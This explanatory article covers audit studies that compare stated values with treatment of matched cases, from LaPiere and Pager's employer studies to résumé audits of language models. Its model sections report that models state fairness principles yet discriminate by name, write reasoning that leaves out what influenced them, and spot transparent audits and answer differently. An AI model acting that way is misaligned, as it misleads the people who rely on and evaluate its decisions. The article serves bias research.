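# Testing language models for gaps between stated values and treatment of matched cases, using field-experiment methods

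## What is an audit of revealed values?

An audit of revealed values tests whether a decision-maker treats similar cases the same way, and compares the result with the decision-maker's stated values. Social scientists developed the method to study employers, landlords and sellers. In the past few years, researchers have also applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

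In a simple audit of revealed values, a researcher asks a model whether an applicant's race should affect a hiring decision, and the model answers that it should not. The researcher then opens a new conversation, pastes in a job advertisement and a résumé under the name Emily Walsh, and asks for a yes or no on a phone interview. In another new conversation, the researcher repeats the request with the same advertisement and résumé, changing only the name, to Lakisha Washington. If the model says yes to Emily and no to Lakisha, either the name made the difference or the model's answers vary by chance. Auditors can't tell which from one pair, so they run thousands.

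In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the résumé half of this test on fourteen models. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, which made 24,024 complete pairs. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one profile at a time.

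### Stated and revealed values

A stated value is what a person or model, when asked, says it values or would do. A revealed value is the priority that an observer infers from how the person or model treats cases. The terms adapt economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. For example, a survey that asks commuters whether they would pay extra for a quieter carriage collects stated preferences, while ticket sales show revealed ones.

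People's stated values often differ from their behavior, which is why audits exist. The sociologist Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, points out that interviews and surveys record beliefs, recollections and predictions, while discrimination is an act. Employers who discriminate may hide it because they fear a lawsuit or want to look good to the interviewer, or they may not know that they do it. The last project he knows of in which employers spoke candidly about discriminating by race dates from the late 1980s.

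With models, the worry comes instead from training: developers train them to give acceptable answers, and a model can learn the acceptable answer to a question about fairness without applying it in its decisions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which GPT-4 and other models of its day largely refused to agree with stereotypes stated outright, yet showed significant bias on indirect tests. Those models are old now, but a newer paper, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), reports that this mismatch, which it calls the "value–action gap", persists even when models reason explicitly about their values first.

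### The matched pair

The basic unit of an audit is the matched pair, two cases that are identical except for the trait being tested. The detail that signals the trait is called the cue. *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (National Academies, 2004) gives as examples the applicant's name, the school attended, and photographs that differ only in skin colour and facial features. Audits of models have also used dialect, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes, and some state the applicant's race or disability directly.

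Audits use fictitious applications because real hiring records are an unreliable way to measure discrimination, as the economists Bertrand and Duflo explain in *Field Experiments on Discrimination* (2016). Researchers used to compare the pay of two groups, adjust for education, experience and other measured variables, and attribute the remaining difference to discrimination. That difference may instead reflect things employers see about workers that aren't in the data. Adjusting for more variables can also hide discrimination, for instance when minority workers have already moved into the industries that treat them fairly. In an audit, the researcher writes the application and so knows everything the employer reads in it.

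An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so studies of human employers usually send résumés that differ a little and assign the names at random. In the best-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They answered each advertisement with two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and put a Black-sounding name on one résumé in each pair. Because the names are assigned at random, any accidental advantage in a particular résumé helps both groups about equally often. An audit of a model can use exactly the same profile twice, as Gao and colleagues did.

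The usual outcome is a callback, meaning an invitation to an interview or some other positive response. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive response, in percentage points. It depends entirely on the discordant pairs, the ones whose two members receive different decisions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, the applicant with the White name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the applicant with the Black name alone in 443. The gap is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs:

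(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

The model gave the same answer twice in the other 22,628 pairs, about 94 per cent. A description of the model should include both this figure and the two-point gap. A model with a gap that small can treat the great majority of pairs identically, but the gap can still add up to many lost interviews if a large employer relies on the model.

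Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the callback rate was about 3.2 percentage points higher for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones, and this is the figure to compare with 2.12. It amounts to 50 per cent more callbacks because so few applicants in either group heard back.

### On paper and in person

An audit study, in the broad sense, is any experiment that presents matched applicants to a real decision-maker and compares the treatment they receive. The two main forms are correspondence studies, which use written applications from fictitious people, and paired testing, which sends two trained people with matched profiles to make the same enquiry in person or by phone.

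In a well-known paired test described by Bertrand and Duflo, Ayres and Siegelman studied bargaining at Chicago car dealerships, which they could not have done by letter. Thirty-eight testers learned a uniform bargaining script and negotiated for 306 cars at 153 dealerships. The two testers in each pair bargained for the same model at the same dealership, in random order and usually within a few days of each other. White men got lower quotes than white women or Black testers of either sex.

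But two live testers never match in every respect that a salesman or an employer might notice, even after long training. They also know what the study is for, and a tester who expects bad treatment may unintentionally bargain in a way that invites it. Written applications avoid both problems and cost far less, but they let researchers observe only the first step, such as whether the employer calls back.

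Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Gaddis uses "paired testing" for any design in which both applicants contact the same firm, on paper or in person. Some labour economists reserve "audit" for studies with live testers, according to Gaebler, Goel and colleagues in the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. Computer scientists use "algorithm audit" for nearly any evaluation of a program. Hiring tests of language models are closest to correspondence studies, since the applicant exists only as text.

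### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

A prompt, the text that a model receives, often has two parts. The company that deploys the model normally writes the system prompt, which sets a role and rules, and the user message contains the request. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the system prompt began "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application" and required a single lowercase word in reply. The user message gave the firm, the job title, the location and the date of the advertisement, followed by the applicant's profile.

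The model processes this text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it and starts again. Picking according to the probabilities is called sampling. For a one-word decision nearly everything hangs on one pick. If *a* is the score for "yes", *b* is the score for "no", and all other tokens are negligible, then

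P(yes) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. Take a model that would answer "yes" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the figure rises to 69 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero it rises to 100, and the model always gives the likelier word.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that each profile gets one repeatable decision. This distorts the results a little. A change of name that lowers the probability of a yes from 90 per cent to 60 leaves the decision unchanged, while one that lowers it from 51 to 49 turns a yes into a no. Gaebler and colleagues left their models at the default temperature and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. In early trials, ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point from run to run. The researchers wanted to detect differences between groups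 as small as a tenth of a point, which required averaging over many applications.

They also checked whether the models had picked up the cue by asking them, in separate prompts, to identify the applicant's race and gender from the altered materials. When the models gave an answer, it closely matched the intended race and gender. Without this check, equal treatment could mean only that the cue was too faint.

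The scores come from training, which has two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing and picks up the patterns of that writing, including its prejudices. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves, typically by rewarding some responses over others. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training reversed the direction of the racial gap between the 2023 model and several later ones. Release dates alone cannot prove this, since much else changed between those models, but *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) finds that post-training changes the weight models place on demographic traits.

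### Asking for an opinion, giving a case

A model's answer to a question about principle need not constrain how it decides a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare the two kinds of answer in *Alignment Revisited*. In one prompt, they ask whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In related prompts, they give the model a sentence about a nurse or an engineer who walks into a room and ask it to fill in "she" or "he". They count the answer to the general question as the stated preference and the choice of pronoun as the revealed one.

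Each prompt needs a fresh conversation. Gu and colleagues warn that a model that has just endorsed a principle tends to stay consistent with it for the rest of the chat, because its earlier answer is now part of its input. A test run in a single chat would therefore understate the gap.

The two questions must also concern the same thing. Another of their general prompts asks whether people put looks above money when they choose a partner. The matching case tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and has it choose between two women. A model could answer "no" and then pick the better-looking woman without contradicting itself, because the general prompt asked about people at large. The permitted answers also affect the result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that measured agreement between stated and revealed preferences changes considerably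 when models may answer "depends" or "equal" instead of choosing a side.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they decide. That text is closer to a stated value than a revealed one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that every model tested was influenced by details that never appeared in its written reasoning.

### When the subject is a model

Tests on models are easy to repeat. A model can judge tens of thousands of applications without tiring or growing suspicious, and the tests are inexpensive. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave three sets of choices to twenty models for about $800 in total. A model also carries nothing from one conversation into the next unless someone supplies it. Researchers who study employers sometimes send each firm only one of two matched applications, to avoid discovery, and then compare averages across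 firms. With a model, they can observe how the same decision-maker responds to both applications, and then run the pair again.

Auditors can also choose whether to show the model one member of a matched pair or both. A model that sees only one applicant has no one to compare them with, but if it sees two who differ only in name, it can easily work out the purpose of the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that models nearly always recognise such transparent audits and declare a tie whenever the two applications have the same content.

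An employer who calls an applicant back spends time and may end up paying a salary. A model gains and loses nothing, and in an audit nobody gets the job. Wang and colleagues think this lack of stakes disqualifies some work described as revealed preference. They object that Gu and colleagues posed hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether a car should swerve, which the model had no reason to treat as real choices. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, a model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. A résumé audit falls somewhere between these designs. No interview follows, but a screening model's whole job is to read a profile and return a yes or a no, so in the audit the model at least does its real task.

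### Value as a pattern in treatment

In an audit, a model's "values" are regularities in how it treats cases, and the word does not imply that the model has convictions. There is a precedent in economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Most economists did not go that far. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real phenomena behind behaviour, much as electrons are real phenomena behind a physicist's readings, and that this view fits scientific practice better.

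Auditors can study a model's preferences and biases without deciding whether the model is conscious or whether its biases are wrong. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, to avoid the question of consciousness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* treats "bias" as a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, whether or not the shift is wrong. For example, a shift caused by an applicant's fluency in the language of the job might be appropriate.

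The thin meaning also limits what a finding of no gap can show. A model's callback gap is zero whether it accepts every applicant or rejects them all.

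## Do people treat applicants as they say they would?

Between 1930 and 1932 Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded how hotels and restaurants treated them. Prejudice against Chinese people was open at the time, and the law restricted their immigration, land ownership and marriages. LaPiere expected many refusals, but the party stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and at 184 restaurants and cafés, and only one, a "rather inferior auto-camp", turned them away. LaPiere judged that staff in 72 of the restaurants took more trouble over them than over ordinary guests.

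Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the same establishments and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, university lecture slides about the study, reports that 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. The establishments had behaved far better during the visits than their replies suggested.

About half of the establishments never replied, but even if all of them would have said yes, there would still be 118 refusals in writing, compared with one in person. LaPiere also wrote to places that the couple had never visited, and 113 of the 128 that answered said no, so the visits probably did not cause the refusals.

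*Attitudes and Behaviour* lists several other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. A desk clerk or a waiter received the couple, while an owner or manager may have answered the letter. LaPiere, a white man, was usually with them, although staff also served the couple 31 times in his absence. The two dressed well, smiled a lot and spoke English without an accent, so they were unlike the strangers an owner might imagine when reading the letter. In 1970 the psychologist Icek Ajzen and colleagues rewrote LaPiere's question to describe the actual guests as a pleasant, well-to-do young couple accompanied by an educated white gentleman. More owners might have said yes to that version. Refusing someone is also easier by post than face to face.

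LaPiere also didn't send a matched white couple, so his trip shows that staff let the Chinese guests in, but not whether white guests would have got a better room. Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, considers the trip impossible to repeat today, so nobody can settle these points by repeating it.

LaPiere mainly concluded that the questionnaire had failed to measure the hotel keepers' attitudes. He defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so in his view the welcome at the front desk showed the attitude. This is close to the economists' idea of revealed preference. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) point out in *Attitudes versus actions* that readers commonly take the study to show a gap between attitudes and behaviour instead.

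In the 1930s, a hotel owner risked little by writing "no". Many white people now say they aren't prejudiced, but researchers still find racial discrimination, so people's statements now tend to be less prejudiced than their behavior, rather than more.

### An audit and a survey in Milwaukee

The best-known case of people treating applicants worse than they said they would comes from the sociologist Devah Pager. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), Pager sent pairs of young men to apply in person for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. The two men in each pair were of the same race and had similar qualifications, but one of them, chosen at random, presented himself as having a felony drug conviction. White pairs visited 150 of the employers and Black pairs visited the other 200.

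Pager used live testers partly because employers usually filled the jobs she studied from people who walked in, so a mailed résumé would have looked odd. Race is also harder to signal on paper, and earlier researchers who studied criminal records by mail had left it out.

*Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?*, a later reanalysis by Brauer, Day and Hammond, gives the callback rates. Employers called back 34 per cent of white testers without a criminal record and 17 per cent of those with one. For Black testers, the rates were 14 and 5 per cent. A record therefore cut callbacks by half for white testers and by nearly two-thirds for Black testers. Black testers without a record were called back no more often than white testers with one.

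Several months later, interviewers surveyed the same employers by telephone, according to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*. They described an applicant to the person in charge of hiring: Chad, aged 23, who had good references and got on well with people. He had served 12 months in prison for a drug felony, had been released the month before and was looking for work. The interviewers described Chad as white or Black to match the testers who had visited that employer. They then asked how likely the employer was to hire him for an entry-level job, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely".

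Of the 350 employers, 177 took part. In 2005, Pager and her colleague Lincoln Quillian reported that 62 per cent of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad, whereas employers had called back 17 per cent of the white testers with a record and 5 per cent of the Black testers with one.

Those percentages describe different sets of employers. The callback rates cover all 350, while the 62 per cent covers only those who answered the survey. Pager and Quillian had both a usable survey answer and an audit result for 156 employers, of whom 11, or 7 per cent, had called back the tester with the record. In the full audit, the rate was about 10 per cent for both races combined. The employers who answered the survey were therefore, if anything, slightly less welcoming than the rest, so the gap between survey answers and callbacks does not depend on which employers responded.

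### A gap in level and a lack of association

Pager and Quillian reported two results that readers often confuse, though either can occur without the other. The first is a gap in level, since many more employers said yes than acted on it. The second is a lack of association, since employers who said yes were hardly more likely to call back than employers who said no.

Suppose 60 of 100 employers say they would hire an applicant like Chad and 40 say they would not. The table shows three possible patterns of callbacks from these employers.

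| | Callbacks from the 60 who say yes | Callbacks from the 40 who say no | Gap in level | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words exaggerate but still predict | 10 | 0 | 50 points | Positive |
| Words exaggerate and predict nothing | 6 | 4 | 50 points | None |
| Words are right on average but predict nothing | 36 | 24 | 0 points | None |

The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a survey. If all employers exaggerate their willingness to hire former prisoners, but those who say they are willing still hire them more often, a charity that places former prisoners can use the answers to decide whom to approach first. It should expect far fewer jobs than the answers suggest. If there is no association between answers and hiring, the charity might as well choose employers at random.

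Pager's view of surveys seems to have shifted. In the dissertation *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2002), Pager warned against treating survey answers as estimates of behaviour, but held that they reveal a great deal about employers' relative preferences. In 2005, Pager told Princeton University that the results cast "strong doubt" on surveys as a guide even to the relative likelihood of hiring.

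The evidence for this stronger claim was a correlation. Pager and Quillian used Kendall's tau-b, a coefficient that is 0 when two things are unrelated and can reach 1 or −1 when they go together perfectly. They got 0.012. Of the 156 employers, 96 had said they were likely to hire Chad and 60 had said they were unlikely to. With 11 callbacks in all, only one split produces that coefficient: seven callbacks from the willing employers and four from the unwilling ones. For a table with two rows and two columns, the calculation is

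tau-b = (7 × 56 − 4 × 89) / √(96 × 60 × 11 × 145) = 36 / 3,031 = 0.012.

Here 89 and 56 are the numbers of willing and unwilling employers who did not call back, and the values under the square root are the totals for each answer and each outcome. Both groups called back about 7 per cent of the time.

LaPiere's study can't be used to measure the association between what establishments said and what they did. Only one turned the couple away and only one answered yes in writing, so there was almost no variation to correlate.

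### Eleven callbacks

Pager and Quillian's article became a standard citation for the view that surveys are a poor guide to conduct. One later author wrote that Pager had "unquestionably demonstrated" the mismatch, although the original article was more measured. Brauer and colleagues object that the study was too small to show that survey answers and conduct were unrelated. Failing to find a relationship is evidence against one only if the study would probably have detected it, and eleven callbacks provide very little data.

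Rare outcomes also keep the coefficient low. If all eleven callbacks had come from willing employers, tau-b would have been only 0.22, because 85 of the 96 willing employers would still not have called. That is the highest value these totals allow, but a reader used to correlations that can reach 1 would take it for a weak relationship.

To find out what the study could have detected, Brauer and colleagues estimated how many callbacks to expect if employers' answers predicted their behavior. They assumed that employers who were "very likely" to hire Chad would call back testers with a record at the average rate for testers without one. Employers who were "somewhat likely" would call them back at the average rate for testers with a record. This gave 13 callbacks from the 96 willing employers. The researchers then divided 13 callbacks between willing and unwilling employers in different ways.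 They counted the association as strong if 11 came from willing employers and two from unwilling ones, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Moving one callback from the willing group to the unwilling group made the association moderate.

They tried four ways of grouping the survey answers. Even with the most favourable, a study of this design would have detected a strong association only 66 per cent of the time. With the least favourable it would have done so 22 per cent of the time. (The section on chance explains how researchers calculate such figures.)

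Next they estimated the difference between the two groups from the real data, treating all callback rates as equally plausible beforehand. With Pager and Quillian's grouping, the estimate was zero, and the 95 per cent interval ran from willing employers calling back 9 percentage points less often to 8 points more often. A strong association falls just inside that interval. Brauer and colleagues put its probability at 3 per cent, so "cannot rule out" is accurate but generous. They put the probability that willing employers called back more often, by any amount, at 52 per cent.

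Employers' answers seemed to match their behaviour better under the other groupings. When Brauer and colleagues compared the "very likely" employers with everyone else, the "very unlikely" employers with everyone else, or only those two extremes, the probability that the more willing group called back more often rose to between 76 and 81 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 22 employers had said "very likely", so one or two callbacks could change the result substantially. The researchers' best guess is that employers who say they are very likely to hire people with records do call them back more often, but they acknowledge that this rests partly on other research about attitudes and behaviour. The Milwaukee data alone support neither this conclusion nor its opposite.

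### A callback is not a job offer

The small sample is much less of a problem for the gap in level, since 62 per cent and 7 per cent are far apart even among 156 employers. But the comparison is problematic because the two percentages measure different things.

Pager and Quillian counted "somewhat likely" as a yes because they thought a callback might be "a very low bar of approval". An interview requires little of an employer, so one who is at all open to hiring a man should be willing to meet him. Brauer and colleagues reply that employers may call back only the people they are very likely to hire. If only the 22 "very likely" answers count, the stated yeses fall to 14 per cent of the 156, and the gap in level shrinks from 55 points to 7.

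Another difference was that Chad had no competitors, whereas every employer in the audit also met the other tester, who was equally qualified and had no record. An employer could honestly say they were somewhat likely to hire Chad and still prefer the tester without a record.

Even among testers without a record, only about 23 per cent got a callback. If interviewers had described a Chad with no conviction, most employers would presumably have said they were likely to hire him, and would have overstated their willingness in his case too. But interviewers asked only about a Chad with a conviction, while the audit compared matched testers with and without a record. Pager and Quillian therefore could not compare the penalty that employers admitted to with the penalty they imposed.

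They could make that comparison for race, because the interviewer described Chad as white to some employers and as Black to others. Princeton University reports that more than 60 per cent were willing to hire him whichever race the interviewer gave. In the audit, white testers with a record were more than three times as likely as Black ones to hear back. If employers generally exaggerated, or the survey question set a low bar, stated willingness should be higher for both men. Neither explains why a 12-point difference in treatment was missing from the answers. This comparison is therefore better evidence than the more famous 62 per cent figure that employers conceal something in their answers. It still rests on about 36 callbacks, and the white and Black testers visited different employers.

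### Asking about the same act

Psychologists had a similar argument after LaPiere's study. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the research and found an average correlation of about 0.15 between attitudes and behaviour, which seemed to confirm that what people say barely predicts what they do. Ajzen and Martin Fishbein responded in 1977 with the principle of compatibility. Under this principle, a question predicts an act well only if it is about the same action, toward the same target, in the same context and at the same time.

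*Attitudes and Behaviour* illustrates the principle with a study by Davidson and Jaccard, who asked married women about their attitudes and then recorded whether they used oral contraceptives over the next two years. Attitudes to birth control in general hardly predicted use, with a correlation of 0.08. The correlation rose to 0.32 for attitudes to oral contraceptives, 0.53 for attitudes to using them, and 0.57 for attitudes to using them in the next two years. A researcher who had asked only the broadest question would have found a large inconsistency that came mostly from the wording.

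By this standard LaPiere's letter was a poor match for his visits, since he asked about a whole "race" but arrived with two particular people. The Milwaukee survey matched the target much better, because Chad closely resembled the testers. It matched the action and the context less well, because the interviewers asked about hiring when the audit recorded callbacks, and they didn't mention the rival applicant. To match the audit more closely, they could have asked whether the employer would call Chad for an interview if an equally qualified man without a record had also applied. They could also have asked another random group of employers the same question about a Chad with no conviction, which would have given the survey its own matched pair.

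## How do résumé audits work, and what have they found?

A résumé audit usually measures only how employers treat applicants, without surveying the same employers for comparison. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes each step of the best-known audit, and later researchers have reused its applicant names and much of its design.

### Inventing the applicants

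Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted realistic résumés that didn't belong to real people. They started with résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted on two websites more than six months earlier, and removed the names and contact details. They then gave the Boston résumés Chicago schools and past employers and sent them to employers in Chicago, who were unlikely to recognise them. They did the reverse with the Chicago résumés.

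Before adding names, the researchers sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones by experience, skills and gaps in employment. They widened the difference by giving the stronger ones a few extras, such as a certificate, a foreign language or an honour. No résumé got all the extras, because an overqualified applicant might put employers off.

To choose first names, they used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, and picked the names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, with thirty people per name. Maurice and Jerome are distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many people didn't hear them that way, so the researchers dropped them. (Names can also suggest social class, which a later section covers.)

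Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, with a greeting recorded by someone of the matching race and sex. The voice was a second cue to the applicant's race and sex, but employers heard it only after deciding to call.

### Sending the résumés and counting replies

From July 2001 to May 2002, the researchers searched the Sunday job advertisements in *The Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They skipped any that told applicants to phone or come in person. For each of the others, they usually picked the two stronger and two weaker résumés that fitted best, assigned the names and sent them, mostly by fax.

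A callback was a phone message or email inviting the applicant to an interview. The addresses were fictitious, so the researchers would have missed any invitation sent by post, but human resources managers told them that employers rarely contact applicants that way.

Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. A White applicant could expect one callback for about every ten applications, and a Black applicant one for about every fifteen. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so the researchers equate the effect of a White name with that of eight more years of experience. This comparison is rough because it extends a one-year estimate to eight years.

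Employers treated the two groups equally for 88 per cent of the advertisements, including the 83 per cent for which nobody got a callback. They favoured White applicants in 8.4 per cent of cases and Black applicants in 3.5 per cent. Accidental differences between the résumés probably explain some of the unequal treatment, but they should help each group about equally often, so they probably don't explain why employers favoured White applicants more than twice as often.

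### Did better résumés help?

Stronger résumés raised the callback rate for White applicants from about 8.5 to nearly 11 per cent, a gain of 2.29 percentage points. For Black applicants the rate rose from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent, a gain of 0.51 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that employers give less attention to the qualifications of applicants with Black-sounding names, which would reduce Black workers' incentive to acquire qualifications.

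This finding is much less certain than the overall gap. The gains differ by about 1.8 points, but the article's significance tests imply a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. The researchers also used a third of the data to predict which résumés would do well, then compared the top and bottom halves of the rest. By that measure, good résumés got 1.89 times as many callbacks as poor ones for White applicants and 1.60 times as many for Black applicants, a smaller but still clear benefit.

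The study also compares stated and revealed values on a small scale. About 29 per cent of the employers called themselves an "Equal Opportunity Employer" in their advertisements. The racial gap in callbacks was no smaller among them, and if anything slightly larger. The phrase may be a formality, so it is weak evidence of what an employer values. Bertrand and Mullainathan add that such employers may attract more Black applicants, which would lower each one's chance of a callback if the employers aim for a fixed racial mix at interviews.

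### Auditing 108 companies

Sending four résumés per advertisement can reveal an average gap across a labour market, but almost nothing about any one employer. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger audit to compare 108 large firms. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, all in different counties. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. The pairs went out a day or two apart to avoid detection. The researchers sent 83,643 applications for about 11,100 jobs.

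Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the White applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black applicants within 30 days. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for the other details on the résumés. The article also reports a gap of 1.6 points, from a model that lets the effect of race vary with age, sex and other traits. That figure applies only to a baseline applicant, such as a man under 40 with no associate degree, so it is not the average gap.

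The 2.1-point gap is about 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black applicants, compared with 50 per cent in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The two gaps are much closer in percentage points. Much of the relative difference comes from the base rate, because employers in the newer study contacted about three times as large a share of applicants.

### A few firms account for much of the gap

Even with hundreds of applications per firm, chance makes some firms look worse than they are and others better. The firms' measured gaps therefore vary more than their true gaps do. Kline and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the part of the variation that chance would produce:

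variance of true gaps ≈ variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a firm's measured gap. After the correction, the true gaps still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The researchers also checked whether a firm's gap in one round of applications predicted its gap in other rounds, and made the same check across states. Both checks gave a similar spread, which would not have happened if the differences between firms were mostly noise.

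Black applicants would have received more replies if employers had treated them like White applicants. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46 per cent of these lost replies, while the fifth that discriminated least accounted for less than 5 per cent.

Identifying which firms discriminate is harder. In a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of firms with no gap, 31 of the 108 firms were flagged. From the pattern of results, Kline and colleagues estimated that at most 39 per cent of the firms, or about 42, had no gap. The test would wrongly flag about two of those 42, or around 7 per cent of the 31 flagged firms. The researchers wanted no more than 5 per cent to be wrongly flagged. A stricter cut-off left 23 firms, of which they expected about one to have no gap.

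The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but its standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points, larger than for race, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Looking only at the average would have suggested that gender made no difference.

Racial gaps were smaller at more profitable firms, at federal contractors and at firms that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers. Bertrand and Mullainathan had not found smaller gaps among federal contractors, but only 11 per cent of their employers were contractors, compared with two-thirds of the firms in this study. These are correlations, so they don't show that centralising hiring would reduce a firm's gap.

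Most of the firms used hiring platforms run by outside companies, which often promote automated screening. Kline and colleagues conclude that these platforms explain only 0.1 per cent of the variation in racial gaps between firms. The decimal point appears to be misplaced, because the standard deviations they report are 0.6 points across platforms and 1.85 across firms, and (0.6 / 1.85)² is about 10 per cent. The platforms still explain far less than industry, which accounts for more than half.

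### Grading firms by name

The 2022 article withheld the companies' names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, published grades for 97 of them, leaving out firms that contacted very few applicants or had too few jobs in the sample. They measured gaps in proportional terms instead of percentage points, since a firm that contacts very few applicants can't have a large percentage-point gap.

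They gave grades because a full ranking would have contained many mistakes. For any two firms, they counted a wrong ordering as four times as bad as a correct ordering is good. If *p* is the probability that firm A discriminates more than firm B, the expected benefit of grading A as worse is

0.25*p* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Firms that the data cannot separate with that much confidence generally share a grade.

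The researchers sorted the firms into three grades. Only two, AutoNation and Genuine Parts, which runs Napa Auto, got the worst grade, with an average penalty of 24 per cent against Black names. Fourteen got the best grade, with an average penalty of 3 per cent. The other 81 were in the middle, often because their estimates were too noisy to place them anywhere else. The researchers expect the grades to put about 4 per cent of all pairs of firms in the wrong order.

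They also produced a version that takes each firm's industry into account. It has four grades and puts nine firms in the worst one, but a firm's grade depends partly on its competitors' results. Disney's own results slightly favoured Black applicants, with a very large margin of error, but it received the worst grade because the sampled Disney jobs were mostly in shops and retailers of that kind did badly overall. Using industry results makes the grades more accurate on average, but it can be unfair to an unusual firm. The researchers caution that the grades are not a finding that any company broke the law.

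### Applying in person in New York

Résumé audits miss employers who hire walk-in applicants, as many of the Milwaukee employers did. For *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market* (2009), Pager, Western and Bonikowski sent teams of young men to apply for 340 entry-level jobs in New York City in 2004. Each team had a white, a Latino and a Black tester, who all applied to the same employers. The researchers chose ten testers from more than 300 candidates and matched them on looks, verbal skills and eye contact. They also hid cameras in the offices of cooperating employers to check that the testers kept to the script.

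They counted a callback or a job offer as a positive response. At the 171 employers the first team visited, white testers got a positive response 31.0 per cent of the time, Latino testers 25.2 per cent and Black testers 15.2 per cent. The difference between white and Latino testers could have been due to chance, but the difference between white and Black testers was too large to be explained that way.

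On the second team, the white tester said he had just left prison after serving 18 months for a drug felony, while the other two had clean records. The white tester got a positive response from 17.2 per cent of 169 employers, the Latino tester from 15.4 per cent and the Black tester from 13.0 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant. The pattern resembles the one in Milwaukee, but the comparison is more direct because all three testers visited the same employers.

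| Audit | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 1.50 |
| Kline and colleagues, online applications | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| Pager and colleagues, in person, no criminal record | 31.0% | 15.2% | 15.8 | 2.04 |

The New York gap is by far the largest, but the audits covered different jobs, cities and years, and the New York study also counted job offers, so the comparison doesn't prove that employers discriminate more face to face. Pager and colleagues found that the effect of race seemed, if anything, weaker when testers had personal contact with the employer.

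The testers' notes also describe treatment that callback rates don't capture. At a clothing shop, the Black tester heard that the job had just gone to someone else, and the Latino tester heard much the same. The white tester applied last, and the employer asked him to start the next morning. In other cases, employers excused a weakness in a white applicant that they held against a minority applicant, or steered minority applicants toward jobs with more physical work and less customer contact. Few employers were openly hostile, so the testers might not have noticed any of this without comparing notes. The notes are limited, however, because at least half of the decisions involved little or no personal contact.

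### Change over time and across countries

In *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 28 field experiments in the United States, covering 55,842 applications. They report that since 1989 white applicants have received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants and 24 per cent more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants did not change over that period, though there was some sign that discrimination against Latinos declined.

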